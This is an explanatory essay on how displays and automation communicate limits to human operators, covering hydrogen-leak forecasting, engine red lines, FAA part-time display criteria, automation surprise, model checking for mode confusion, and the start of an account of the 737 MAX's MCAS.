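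Hawk's circles show the aircraft that its rules identify as a risk. With a learned model, however, a separate calculation has to work out which inputs mattered most, and that calculation can be wrong. For a neural network, the resulting list is usually an approximation of what the network does, and it could look sensible to an expert even if the limit depends on something else. Regulators require explainable systems, so designers have the problem of showing that an explanation is accurate as well as easy to understand.

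### A forecast with an independent shutdown behind it

Designers can limit the damage from a wrong estimate by not using the estimate in the automatic protection. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) propose this for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen, in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. Leaking hydrogen can build up in the enclosed space where the pipe meets the ship's tank, and it can burn once it makes up 4 per cent of the air. Ordinary sensors measure only the current concentration, and a detailed simulation of the gas takes hours.

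The proposed system forecasts hydrogen concentrations in seconds. During the first 10 seconds of a leak, seven small neural networks estimate how fast hydrogen is escaping, and the system averages their results. A Gaussian process model then predicts the concentration throughout the space. It also calculates the uncertainty of its predictions, which is generally higher where it has little data. Operators see a map of the predicted concentration and another of the confidence in it.

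If the forecast approaches the 4 per cent limit, the system recommends measures such as slower fuelling or more ventilation, and the operators decide whether to take them. A separate emergency shutdown, built with conventional logic, closes the valves automatically if the sensors detect hydrogen above the limit, regardless of the forecast. Operators can also trigger it by hand.

With this division, a forecast that is too high may lead to unnecessary ventilation, and one that is too low leaves the operators without their early warning. Neither error can switch off the automatic shutdown. But the two systems use the same sensors, so a faulty sensor could mislead the operators and delay the shutdown at the same time.

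Flehmig and colleagues tested the models on data from 10 computer simulations and 22 experiments in a 5.8-metre channel. One version of the second model produced narrow 95 per cent intervals that often missed the true concentration during large leaks. The version they chose had wider 95 per cent intervals, which contained 99.0 per cent of the test readings.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds. The 14,694 readings came from only four tests, and readings from the same leak tend to share errors. The model also appears to have used the true leak rate, which operators wouldn't know. When it used the estimated rate instead, its average error rose from about 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen.

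The 95 per cent intervals were 12.8 percentage points wide on average. Flehmig and colleagues consider them informative compared with the range of concentrations in the data, which reached about 31 per cent. But the operators' decision depends on a limit of 4 per cent. An interval of average width centred on a forecast of 8 per cent runs from 1.6 to 14.4 per cent, so the operators can't tell whether the gas will be able to burn.

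The system performs worst in the most dangerous cases. It severely underestimated leaks of more than 1 gram per second because the training data contained few of them. Underestimating a leak makes the forecast too low. Disagreement among the seven networks can serve as a warning, but networks trained on the same few large leaks may all make the same mistake.

A conformal bound would not easily solve this problem. Readings from the same leak are related, so each calibration case should be a whole leak. The data contain only 26 distinct leaks, and 95 per cent coverage requires at least 19 of them for calibration, which would leave at most 7 for training both models.

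Several parts of the proposal remain recommendations. The researchers have not yet built the monitor that would flag unfamiliar conditions. They advise operators to take a preventive measure rather than wait when uncertainty is high, which is sensible because unnecessary ventilation is much less harmful than an explosion. They also want operators to help develop the system or be trained to read its uncertainty, but they did not test the display with operators.

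Flehmig and colleagues argue that acting cautiously on an uncertain forecast adds no risk, because the shutdown is independent. But operators who believe a reassuring forecast may start the ventilation later, or wait longer before shutting down by hand, than they would have with the sensors alone. Only a trial with operators could show how often this happens and whether the early warnings make up for it.

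*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar separation for satellites. A neural network chooses how a satellite should move, and a separate program checks each command against 14 safety constraints. If a command would break one, the program changes it. The operator can set the limits and sees both the action the network chose and the one the satellite took. By comparing them, the operator can tell when the program has changed a command, even if nobody can explain the network's choice.

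The networks came to depend on the checking program in risky situations, instead of learning to act safely themselves, unless the training penalised them for needing a correction. It is still unknown whether human supervisors would come to depend on it in the same way, because Hobbs and colleagues left studies with operators to future work.

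## When certification rules allow a limit to be left off the display

If an automatic system keeps a machine within a limit, the operator may not need to see that limit all the time. Airliner cockpits, for example, used to show engine readings on dials that were always visible, typically one for each reading that the regulations require. Many airliner engines now have a full authority digital engine control (FADEC), a computer that regulates the engine and can stop its rotors from turning too fast. Manufacturers can therefore hide some readings, along with their limits, until the crew needs them.

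On a Boeing 787, the crew normally sees only the primary engine readings. The secondary ones appear when the crew selects them or when conditions require them, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Powerplant Indications Task Team Report*.

### Six criteria for part-time display

The FAA sets out six criteria in paragraph 6.3.3 of its advisory circular AC 25-11B, the guidance on electronic displays that also covers low-speed markings. They apply when a regulation requires a reading but the crew needs it only in certain phases of flight:

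1. Safety does not depend on showing the reading continuously in all normal phases of flight.
2. The reading appears automatically in the phases that require it, when its value is abnormal, or when it would be relevant during a failure.
3. The crew can call it up without disturbing other required information.
4. If it fails to appear when required, the effects, including any that make other failures worse, stay within what the safety regulations allow.
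5. It does not clutter the display unacceptably, even if several hidden readings appear at once.
6. If the crew might not notice it, an alert or other signal accompanies it.

The circular is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another way of meeting the regulations. The fourth criterion is the firmest because it refers to binding rules, under which the acceptable likelihood of a failure depends on how hazardous the failure is.

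The 2007 version of the circular, as quoted by the AIA, did not mention abnormal values in the second criterion. Their later addition matters because a reading can leave its normal range before any system detects a failure.

The second and fifth criteria can conflict because a serious failure can make many hidden readings relevant at once, when the crew has little time to sort through them.

The FAA is stricter about readings that the airworthiness regulations require than about some other information that pops up. If a terrain or traffic display is in the wrong mode to show a hazard and cannot switch by itself, a message prompting the crew to change the settings is enough. A required reading should appear whatever the settings are. The readings for setting and monitoring thrust should always be in view unless the manufacturer can show that this is unnecessary.

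### Equivalent to a full-time display

Manufacturers should also demonstrate "a usability level and functionality equivalent to a full-time display". The 2007 version called for an equivalent level of safety. A manufacturer might have met that standard by arguing that a less cluttered display made up for a lost function. Under the present wording, it has to account for each function of the full-time display.

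The FAA works through the example of N2, the speed of an engine's core rotor. A full-time N2 dial helped pilots start the engine, for instance by showing when to add fuel, and sometimes helped them set power. It gave reasonable assurance that the rotor would not turn fast enough to damage its structure. It also showed the normal, precautionary and limit values, and let the crew see the margin to a limit shrink as the engine deteriorated.

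FADEC took over keeping N2 within its limit, airlines introduced monitoring programmes that detect deteriorating engines, and newer displays could show N2 automatically when something was abnormal. The FAA concluded that together these developments made a full-time N2 dial unnecessary.

Equivalence therefore allows a computer or a maintenance programme to take over functions that the crew performed using the dial, as long as someone or something still performs them. Engine starting is harder to hand over completely. Some engines accelerate so slowly in flight that a start takes more than two minutes, and a crew that cannot see the engine's progress might abandon a start that would have succeeded.

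### How an engine limit becomes a red line

Engine manufacturers propose the limits and support many of them with a 150-hour endurance test. The limits for rotor speed and turbine temperature are averages of the maximum values reached in that test. The oil temperature limit is the oil temperature at which the manufacturer ran the test. The FAA publishes these values in a data sheet for the engine type.

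Under section 25.1521 of the US airworthiness regulations, the limits for an engine on an aircraft may not exceed those in the engine's data sheet. Section 25.1549, *Powerplant and auxiliary power unit instruments*, requires a red line at each maximum and, if applicable, minimum safe operating limit. Normal ranges are green, and takeoff and precautionary ranges are yellow.

Section 25.1322 covers alerts and ties their colours to how quickly the crew has to respond:

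| Alert | What the crew has to do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice immediately and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Notice and perhaps respond later | Any except red or green |

Together, these sections can produce two colours for the same event. On some aircraft, when the engine oil gets too hot, the gauge turns red because the temperature has passed a certified limit. But the accompanying message is amber because the crew has time to deal with the problem.

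Crews may also be trained not to respond to a red indication. On a worn engine, the exhaust gas temperature reading sometimes turns red during takeoff although nothing has failed, and Boeing tells crews not to respond to this above 80 knots.

Red has sometimes implied less urgency than this. The FAA's 1985 guidelines for engine instruments used it for a condition beyond authorised limits that requires a specific action, which the flight manual should describe. That action might be to reduce thrust at a convenient moment.

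Many displays already let a reading exceed a limit briefly before it turns red. Rotor speed and exhaust temperature, for example, often have two limits. The reading turns red if it passes the higher one or stays above the lower one for longer than a set time, such as 5 or 20 seconds. A pilot who sees a normal colour therefore can't be sure the value is below the lower limit.

Section 25.1521 also contains a limited form of the argument for omission. As the AIA quotes it, some readings need no separate aircraft limit if the installation's design, or another limit, keeps them within the engine's limit in normal operation. The exception does not account for failures of the installation.

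### The task team's case against automatic red

The AIA's task team included engineers from Boeing, Airbus, General Electric and Rolls-Royce as well as regulators from the United States, Canada and Britain. It met mainly between 2001 and 2006 and was still updating its report in 2014. The members endorsed the report, but their employers did not necessarily agree with it.

The team argues that pilots are no longer the main safeguard for engine limits. FADEC limits rotor speed, and an independent safeguard protects the engine if FADEC fails. If a main shaft breaks, the turbine can overspeed in less than a second, too quickly for a pilot to prevent it.

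Pilots rarely get a useful warning before parts of a rotor break through the engine casing, the most dangerous kind of engine failure. The team cites an unpublished study of such failures from 1984 to 1989, which found that the crew had no indication beforehand in 93 per cent of them. In the other 7 per cent, a reading might have gone out of range, but there is no record of whether it did.

The team also argues that many engine limits are meant to control wear. Maintenance manuals allow some engines that slightly exceed a limit to return to service without an inspection. One certification test requires an engine to run for five minutes at 75 °F (about 42 °C) above its temperature limit. An engine that exceeds a limit in flight may need repairs sooner, but the aircraft is usually in no immediate danger.

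For oil temperature, the team mentions an evaluation covering 10 years and 14 million engine cycles, each roughly one flight. It found about 90 cases of high oil temperature, none associated with a fire. This supports an amber marking, though 90 cases are too few to rule out a small risk of fire. If one case in 30 led to a fire, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 90.

The third argument is that red marks can provoke hasty action. During one takeoff, an engine overheated on a four-engined aircraft. An amber light came on at about 80 knots and a red one at 120. The crew abandoned the takeoff at about 163 knots, and the aircraft ran off the side of the runway and lost all its landing gear. In another case, red overtemperature lights came on for both engines. The crew abandoned the takeoff at about 148 knots, and a tyre burst. An inspection found nothing wrong with either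 engine.

The team therefore proposes colouring limits according to how soon the crew has to act. Most readings outside their limits would turn amber, and the display could delay the colour change until the critical part of the takeoff was over. The team also proposes letting manufacturers omit some required engine readings if the remaining ones support the operating procedures, the safety assessment and maintenance.

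It sometimes calls for showing more, such as a new alert that identifies which engine has failed, because some crews have shut down the wrong one. This single alert can replace separate messages about the electrical, hydraulic and oil problems that follow an engine failure.

The team, however, opposed making an alert for engine surge compulsory. In a surge, the airflow through an engine breaks down, often with a loud bang. The FAA had suggested alerting crews within one second, including during takeoff, when it expected the alert to be most useful. The team thought crews near V1, the speed above which they should normally continue the takeoff, would hardly have time to understand the alert and might stop unnecessarily.

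### What the accident data can support

The team's main evidence is a 1998 industry report on engine malfunctions to which crews responded inappropriately. It documents 79 such events, 34 of them accidents, on Western-built commercial aircraft weighing more than 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) between 1959 and 1996. These totals do not distinguish crews who overreacted to a red limit from those who misidentified a failed engine or lost control after a real failure.

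The events also have no comparison group. According to the same report, crews handle the vast majority of engine malfunctions correctly. To find out whether red marks cause mistakes, researchers would also need to know how often crews saw such a mark and responded correctly.

A later study counted 21 events from 1992 to 2000 in which an engine malfunction and an inappropriate response contributed to a fatal accident or the loss of an aircraft. No other engine-related hazard had a higher count. But 11 of the 21 involved turboprops, on which some malfunctions do require immediate action, so those 11 are weak evidence that jet crews react too quickly.

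Exceeding an engine limit was not among the study's ten leading hazards, which the team takes as a sign that exceedances are not dangerous in themselves. The team acknowledges the objection that exceedances may cause few accidents because crews and controls keep engines within their limits, but replies by pointing to the accidents caused by inappropriate responses. It gives accident ratios of 0.0005 and 0.0003 for two levels of severity and converts them to three to five accidents per 1,000 malfunctions, but the correct figure is three to five per 10,000.

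The most direct evidence about colour comes from a General Electric study of engine problems that arose above 100 knots during takeoffs between 1975 and 1996. The study calculated how often crews abandoned the takeoff after V1. Crews who could not hear or feel the problem were three to four times as likely to make this mistake when a red or amber light came on as when only the temperature pointer moved into an amber band.

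Amber lights did no better than red ones, and may have done worse. This undermines the idea that changing a limit from red to amber would by itself make crews calmer. It gives more support to the proposal to suppress lights and colour changes during takeoff, as the team also concludes. Another weakness of the comparison is that the red light meant fire and came with a bell, whereas the amber light meant engine failure. Crews may have reacted to the meaning of the lights as much as to their appearance.

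### Why the red line still has defenders

Automatic protection does not cover every limit. Most airliner engines have no system that keeps exhaust gas temperature within its limit during operation. FADEC sets thrust from tables designed to avoid excessive temperatures, but the crew must protect the engine if something fails.

The consequences of hot oil also depend on the type of engine. On most jets it mainly threatens the engine itself, but on a turboprop it can weaken the gearbox that drives the propeller, and the aircraft could lose the propeller. So a rule that made oil temperature limits amber on every aircraft would be wrong for turboprops.

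FAA staff raised another objection when they met the task team in 2004. They accepted that engines have usually survived small exceedances, but pointed out that the FAA does not dictate how much margin an engine has beyond its limit, so manufacturers might remove some of it in future designs to save money. Someone at the meeting replied that an engine with no margin would be too unreliable to sell.

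Certification tests show values at which an engine will run but not those at which it won't, as the AIA report acknowledges, so the point where danger begins may be unknown. Manufacturers would need more evidence, possibly at considerable cost, to separate limits that protect the aircraft from those that protect the engine. Until they have it, a red line at the highest demonstrated value is cautious but defensible.

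Red lines are also familiar, because generations of pilots have learned that red marks a limit and many have seen the same convention on a car's rev counter. A pilot who moves between aircraft with different colours might mistake an amber limit for a caution. Some pilots already make this mistake with exhaust temperature. Boeing marks the highest temperature for continuous running in amber, and they think they may stay above it as long as they are careful.

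For this reason, the team recommends that specialists in human factors and flight operations test any new scheme before the rule changes. They would have to show that it works at least as well as the present displays and doesn't cause confusion in a fleet that still has red lines. The team's analysis of engine failures can't show this, because it covers what engines withstand, not how pilots read colours.

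### What has changed since the report

The red-line requirement remains in section 25.1549. The section's wording dates from an amendment of March 1977, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, and an online copy of the Code checked in February 2026 has the same wording.

The rule for large helicopters has changed slightly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) required a green arc or line for normal ranges, but under the newer wording of *Powerplant instruments*, they may be green or unmarked. Helicopter engine limits still needed a red line in the official Code as of June 2026. The task team had wanted to drop the compulsory marking of normal ranges on airliners as well.

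The guidance on part-time display has changed further. The FAA included much of the team's advice in the 2007 circular and revised the criteria again in 2014. The FAA's draft of a later revision would not replace any pages in the chapter that contains the six criteria.

The FAA therefore gives manufacturers more freedom to hide an engine reading than to change the colour of its limit. To depart from the red-line rule, a manufacturer generally needs a formal finding that its design is equally safe. The team complained that such findings had become routine paperwork. European and Canadian regulators give more weight to the purpose of the rules when interpreting them, though the team said this makes no difference to the finished aircraft.

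### Testing the argument on an engine

The case for leaving a limit off the display rests on three premises:

- An automatic protection reliably keeps the value within its limit.
- No normal task requires the crew to see the value or its margin.
- If either of these ceases to be true, the value and its limit appear in time for the crew to act.

If all three premises are true, the crew loses little when the limit is hidden. The FAA's six criteria deal mainly with the second and third. Automatic protection appears only in the N2 example, as part of the reason the crew no longer needs a full-time dial.

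When an engine's FADEC is working, there is good reason to think the core rotor will stay within its speed limit without the crew monitoring it, because the rotor has an independent safeguard as well as FADEC. The crew don't need to see the speed in cruise, but they often do during a start, so it has to be displayed then. Hiding it for the rest of the flight is reasonable as long as it also appears when it becomes abnormal.

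Exhaust gas temperature on the same engine is a harder case. Most engines have no automatic protection for it, so the first premise is true only while nothing goes wrong. If the manufacturer hides the temperature, safety depends heavily on the third premise.

When a degraded FADEC is in an alternate mode and commands a fan speed above the maximum, Boeing's Engine Limit Protection procedure has the pilot pull back the thrust lever until the speed is within its limit again. Automatic protection is no longer working, and the pilot needs to know both the fan speed and its limit, so the first two premises are false in this case.

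The display can still help the pilot if it shows the fan speed and its maximum early enough. Suppose the control degrades when the speed is at 95 per cent of its limit, and the speed then rises by half a percentage point per second. The pilot needs 6 seconds to notice and respond. If the reading appears only at the limit, the speed will reach 103 per cent before the pilot reduces it. If it appears as soon as the protection is lost, the pilot can act at 98 per cent.

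It is therefore better to display a hidden limit when automatic protection is lost than when the limit is exceeded. ETCS can hide its intervention speed for longer because the automatic brake is still available, but an engine display must show the limit once the crew has to protect the engine.

The second premise also depends on what counts as a task. The task team would accept a number without a scale if no procedure requires the crew to control the value, keep it within its limit or work out its margin. The team expressly excludes the habit of scanning the instruments and comparing one engine with another from these tasks. A pilot who does this may notice one engine running slightly faster or hotter than the other before either reaches a limit. Hiding the readings removes that chance, even if no written procedure changes.

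A faulty sensor can make all three premises false at once. If it reads too low, FADEC may let the rotor run too fast, and the display will not show the reading because it appears normal. A full-time display would show the same wrong value, but the crew might notice that it differed from the other engine's. A manufacturer that hides the reading therefore needs another way to detect the fault, such as a second sensor or an automatic comparison between engines.

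To understand what a newly visible reading means, the crew also has to know that the protection exists. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, did not know about its flight-control function MCAS. An alert that shows only a high fan speed could leave the crew looking for an engine fault. If it also shows that the limit protection has failed, they know that they now have to keep the speed down themselves.

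## Automation surprise and a formal test of what a display may omit

A pilot who doesn't know that an engine's limit protection has failed will expect the thrust lever to work as usual. Human factors researchers call the result an automation surprise. The term became widely known through a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who used it for situations in which automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they did.

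In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) summarise how these surprises tend to happen. The automation acts without a command immediately beforehand, the user does not fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The crew notices only when the aircraft behaves strangely, which may be too late.

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes mode confusion as one kind of automation surprise. It arises when the automation is in a different mode from the one the pilot has in mind. For example, if a dial sets the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another, a pilot who mistakes the mode will get a very different descent from the one intended. A pilot who knows the mode can still be surprised, for instance if a faulty sensor makes the automation reduce thrust.

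Startle is a reflex, such as flinching at a loud bang. It can happen without automation, and many automation surprises involve no startle because the pilot only gradually realises something is wrong.

### How often pilots are surprised

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots recruited through the pilots' union, websites and pre-flight briefings. They asked the pilots, who had a median of 7,500 flight hours, to describe the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 reported an event.

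The researchers estimated that a pilot has about three such surprises a year. In 90 per cent of the events, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one event damaged an aircraft. They expected each pilot to have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

De Boer and Dekker used the same survey to compare two explanations. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute surprises to complacency, in which people who trust automation too much stop checking it. Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field think pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and revise that understanding when its mismatch with what they see becomes too large. The first explanation suggests making operators more resistant to complacency, while the second suggests training them with ambiguous and conflicting information and examining what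 makes the system hard to understand.

The answers seemed to favour the second explanation in three ways:

- **Trust:** 59 per cent of the pilots said the event had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 9 per cent reported a large drop. The complacency model predicts that even one contradiction can reduce trust considerably.
- **Discovery:** 89 per cent had noticed the surprise themselves, 7 per cent through an alerting system and 5 per cent through a colleague. De Boer and Dekker argue that complacent pilots would have depended more on alerts and colleagues.
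- **Causes:** Pilots could name several causes. They blamed a system malfunction in 63 per cent of the events, wrong manual input in 24 per cent and a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems in 19 per cent. They mentioned excessive trust 38 times and poor awareness of the situation 25 times.

None of these results is strong evidence against complacency. Pilots who have had several surprises a year may already have adjusted their trust, so one more would hardly change it. The researchers also asked about moments when pilots had wondered what the automation was doing, so a complacent pilot who never noticed a problem had nothing to report.

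The evidence on causes depends on how De Boer and Dekker interpret "system malfunction". They argue that real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft, so most pilots who reported one had probably misunderstood a system that was working as designed. This is plausible, but they did not investigate the individual events. Without this interpretation, excessive trust was about as common a cause as lack of knowledge. The 38 mentions of excessive trust equal 21 per cent of the 180 events. De Boer and Dekker give 12 per cent because they divide by all 315 causes the pilots named.

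The survey therefore shows that surprises are common and usually harmless, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* distinguishes two main causes, an inadequate mental model and inadequate information about the automation's state, which need different remedies. Training can improve a mental model, but if two states look the same on the display, even a perfectly trained pilot can't always tell them apart. Engineers can search for such states before anyone flies the aircraft.

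### A climb that did not stop

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. One crew, at 2,100 feet, received permission to climb to 5,000. The captain set the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that levels the aircraft off at the selected altitude.

At about 4,000 feet, the captain changed how the autopilot controlled the climb. Three seconds later, the autopilot began to level off, which also disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. This cancelled the levelling-off, and with capture disarmed, nothing would start it again. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500, after the captain had said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

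The capture function had armed but then disarmed itself. The only indication that the aircraft might now climb past its target altitude was a small display window that had changed from "ALT" to blank.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) showed how a computer could find this problem. Rushby described the autopilot as a state machine, a list of possible states and the events that move the machine from one to another. His model contained only the four relevant autopilot modes, whether capture was armed, and events such as "near the selected altitude", and left out speed and exact altitude.

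Rushby then wrote a second, simpler state machine for a pilot's likely expectations. In this mental model, once the pilot arms capture, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot disarms it. The two models agree as long as

pilot expects to level off = capture is armed or the aircraft is already levelling off.

A program called Murφ tried the events in every possible order and looked for a state in which this was false. This kind of exhaustive search is called model checking. In about a quarter of a second, it found the sequence from the simulator:

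| Event | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot arms altitude capture | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the selected altitude | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects a new climb rate | No | Yes |

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the same flaw by examining a specification by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached the target altitude. Rushby checked a version of this repair and found a new mismatch. If the pilot told the autopilot to hold the current altitude, capture would disarm, although the pilot expected it to stay armed.

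Rushby corrected this mismatch and found another. If the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel the function while the aircraft was levelling off, the aircraft would continue to level off. Rushby changed the model so that the button had no effect at that stage, and the next search found no mismatch in any of the seven states the model could reach.

A simulator trial with test pilots could easily miss these two further mismatches, because pilots can try only a small share of the possible sequences. Rushby had shown that the method worked, but because he did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, he had not shown that the repaired design was safe to fly.

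### Checking a display for a forgetful pilot

A pilot may understand the automation and still forget what state it is in. Rushby represented this by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief about capture at any time. The search immediately found many mismatches.

He then added a light that was on whenever capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot looked at it before every action. The models now had to agree only after each of the pilot's actions, because that is when the pilot's prediction needs to be correct. With the repaired autopilot, the search found no errors. With the light, the pilot therefore did not need to remember whether capture was armed.

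In this model, the pilot always looks at the light, and looking takes no time. In the simulator, the "ALT" window went blank a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel, so he could not have noticed in time to change his mind. A formal check can show that a display contains the necessary information, but this one did not show that a person would have time to use it.

### Three ways a display can be wrong

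Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel developed a more general method. Their *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* deals with the information an interface provides, not its graphic design. The method also covers manuals and training material, because users form their expectations from these as well as from the display.

Analysts begin with a model of the machine and a description of the task. They sort the machine's states into classes that the user has to tell apart to do the task, such as "below the limit" and "over the limit". They then write a user model, which describes what the display shows and what the user has learned about the effect of each event.

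The analysts run both models together, so that every event moves the machine and the user model at the same time. They look for three kinds of mismatch:

- In an **error state**, the user model and the machine are in different classes. For example, the user expects the machine to be at its limit, but it is over the limit.
- In a **blocking state**, the user could make the machine change state but does not know it. For example, a reset button would restore a lost protection, but neither the display nor the manual mentions it.
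- In an **augmenting state**, the user expects to be able to make a change that the machine will not make. For example, the display offers a reset, but pressing the button does nothing.

An interface passes if the combined model can never reach any of these states. A display can show the present state correctly and still fail because it omits something the operator needs to predict what will happen next.

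### An illustration: protection available and protection lost

An operator controls the speed of an imaginary motor with a lever. Two computers, A and B, take turns protecting the motor. If the operator pushes the lever all the way, the computer in charge stops the speed from rising past the limit. If the protection fails, the same push takes the motor over the limit.

The motor has six states. The table shows where each event leads, and a dash means that the event cannot happen or changes nothing:

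| State | Push lever | Release lever | Computers swap | Protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below limit, A | At limit, A | – | Below limit, B | Below limit, unprotected |
| Below limit, B | At limit, B | – | Below limit, A | Below limit, unprotected |
| Below limit, unprotected | Over limit | – | – | – |
| At limit, A | – | Below limit, A | At limit, B | Over limit |
| At limit, B | – | Below limit, B | At limit, A | Over limit |
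| Over limit | – | Below limit, unprotected | – | – |

Suppose the display shows only whether the speed is below, at or over the limit. The operator has learned that pushing the lever takes the motor to the limit and no further. The protection then fails while the motor is running below the limit, and the display still correctly shows "below limit". The operator pushes the lever, expecting the speed to level off at the limit, but it goes over. The combined model has reached an error state, even though every indication was true when the operator read it.

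The display therefore has to distinguish "protection available" from "protection lost" before the operator pushes the lever. It doesn't have to show whether computer A or B is in charge, because every event has the same result for the operator's task under either one.

### Reducing a display to what the task needs

Heymann and Degani's method can also produce an interface, by finding which machine states can share an indication. The rule is

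two states may share an indication only if they belong to the same class, and every event leads from them to states that may also share an indication.

The second half of this rule refers to itself, so the algorithm works by elimination. It first separates every pair of states that are in different classes. It then separates each remaining pair if some event leads from it to a pair already separated, and repeats this step until it finds no more pairs to separate.

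For the motor, the classes are "below", "at" and "over" the limit. After the first step, three pairs remain among the states below the limit and one between the two states at the limit. A push leads to the limit from "below limit, A" and "below limit, B", but to over the limit from "below limit, unprotected", so the algorithm separates the unprotected state from the other two. It doesn't separate A from B, or the two states at the limit from each other. The six states therefore need only four indications: below the limit with protection, below the limit without it, at the limit, and over the limit.

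The result depends on the task. A technician who has to repair computer A needs to know which computer is in charge, so the states under A and B start in different classes and the algorithm never merges them.

A small change in the machine can also change what the display may omit. Suppose B becomes a spare that takes over when A fails, instead of taking turns with A, and the protection is lost when B fails too. At the limit, one failure now has no visible effect under A but takes the motor over the limit under B, so the algorithm separates these two states. In the next round, it also separates A from B below the limit, because a push now leads to two states that need different indications, and the display then needs all six indications.

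Rushby's weaker test, which requires the models to agree only after the operator's own actions, would still allow four indications if the display updated after every failure. But an operator who knows that the spare is already in use can stay well below the limit in case it fails. The stricter rule preserves this option but makes the display more crowded.

The number of indications that remain also reflects the machine's complexity. Rushby suggests that if even the simplest adequate mental model needs many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. In that case, designers should simplify the automation instead of adding indicators. He also suggests comparing a pilot's mental model of one aircraft type with the behaviour of another, to find the differences that conversion training should emphasise.

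The algorithm is stricter than regulators' criteria for part-time displays, though it answers only part of the question they address. It identifies an event after which the absence of an indication would matter, so an engineer does not have to judge whether a hidden indication seems relevant. But it treats every possible event alike, so a failure that happens once in a billion hours can require an indication just as a daily event can.

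### What the test cannot find

The test can find only problems that exist in the models. At Amsterdam, as Feary and Roth point out, one autothrottle message stood for two different behaviours. The crew would have expected one, but the other was in effect. An analyst who had modelled both behaviours could have found the shared message, but one who assumed that the radio altimeter always worked might have left out the behaviour that mattered.

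The models must also be small enough to search. A speed or temperature can take so many values that analysts usually replace it with a few categories, such as Rushby's "near" and "arrived". If the model allows more sequences of events than the real machine, the search may report impossible problems, but the extra sequences won't make it miss a real mismatch. The search can miss one if the categories hide a difference that matters. For instance, a model that treats every approach to a limit alike can't show that a fast approach leaves no time to respond.

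Analysts can't observe a user's mental model directly, so they have to infer it from manuals, training material and expert opinion. If the models are right, passing the test shows that one plausible user would not be surprised, but someone with a different misunderstanding of the system still might be.

Rushby acknowledges that his method does not address excessive demands on attention or difficulty in recalling the right mental model. His model of a forgetful pilot covers only one kind of lapse, and it treats a light in an awkward corner the same as one directly in front of the pilot.

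Researchers have tried to fill some of these gaps. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang) adds the likelihood of human error, because a proof that an error could cause harm does not show how often it would. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the exhaustive search with a simulation of the pilot and aircraft over time. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues) uses psychology alongside formal models.

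Learned estimates are harder to test because a neural network that calculates a limit from hundreds of measurements has too many possible inputs for this kind of search. Analysts can instead model only the network's outputs, for example as "estimate available", "outside tested conditions" and "no estimate". They can then check whether the display distinguishes these states and whether operators can predict what the automation will do in each.

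The category "estimate available" covers both correct and incorrect estimates. If the network overestimates the limit, an operator who stays just below the displayed limit will exceed the true one. The same action is safe when the estimate is correct, so the rule requires separate indications for the two states. But a display cannot separate them if no sensor or monitor can detect the error.

The designers then have to change the machine. An independent protection that stops it at the true limit, without using the estimate, would make both states safe. The two states could then share an indication if the task is only to stay within the limit, but not if the operator also has to know in advance whether the machine will stop.

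## Accidents in which a computed function was hidden or its warning misled

Heymann and Degani's test applies to the manual as well as the display. When the Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, its pilot manual did not describe MCAS, a flight-control function that could repeatedly push the nose down. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

Three failures can leave a crew uninformed. A function is undisclosed if the crew don't know it exists, and its activation is unannounced if nothing in the cockpit indicates that it is acting. A warning is wrongly suppressed if the computer keeps it silent while the danger continues. A better manual can fix the first failure, but the other two require changes to the display or the warning logic.

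### What MCAS measured and commanded

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, they generate extra lift, so the pilot can raise the nose further with less effort than the certification rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. According to AirlineRatings, MCAS extended the speed trim system, which already adjusted the stabiliser automatically.

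MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It read the angle of attack from just one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second for up to 9.26 seconds:

0.27 × 9.26 = 2.5 degrees nose-down.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the stabilizer by at most about 0.6 degrees. That version also required a high load factor, so a faulty angle-of-attack sensor alone could not trigger it. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees and dropped the load-factor condition.

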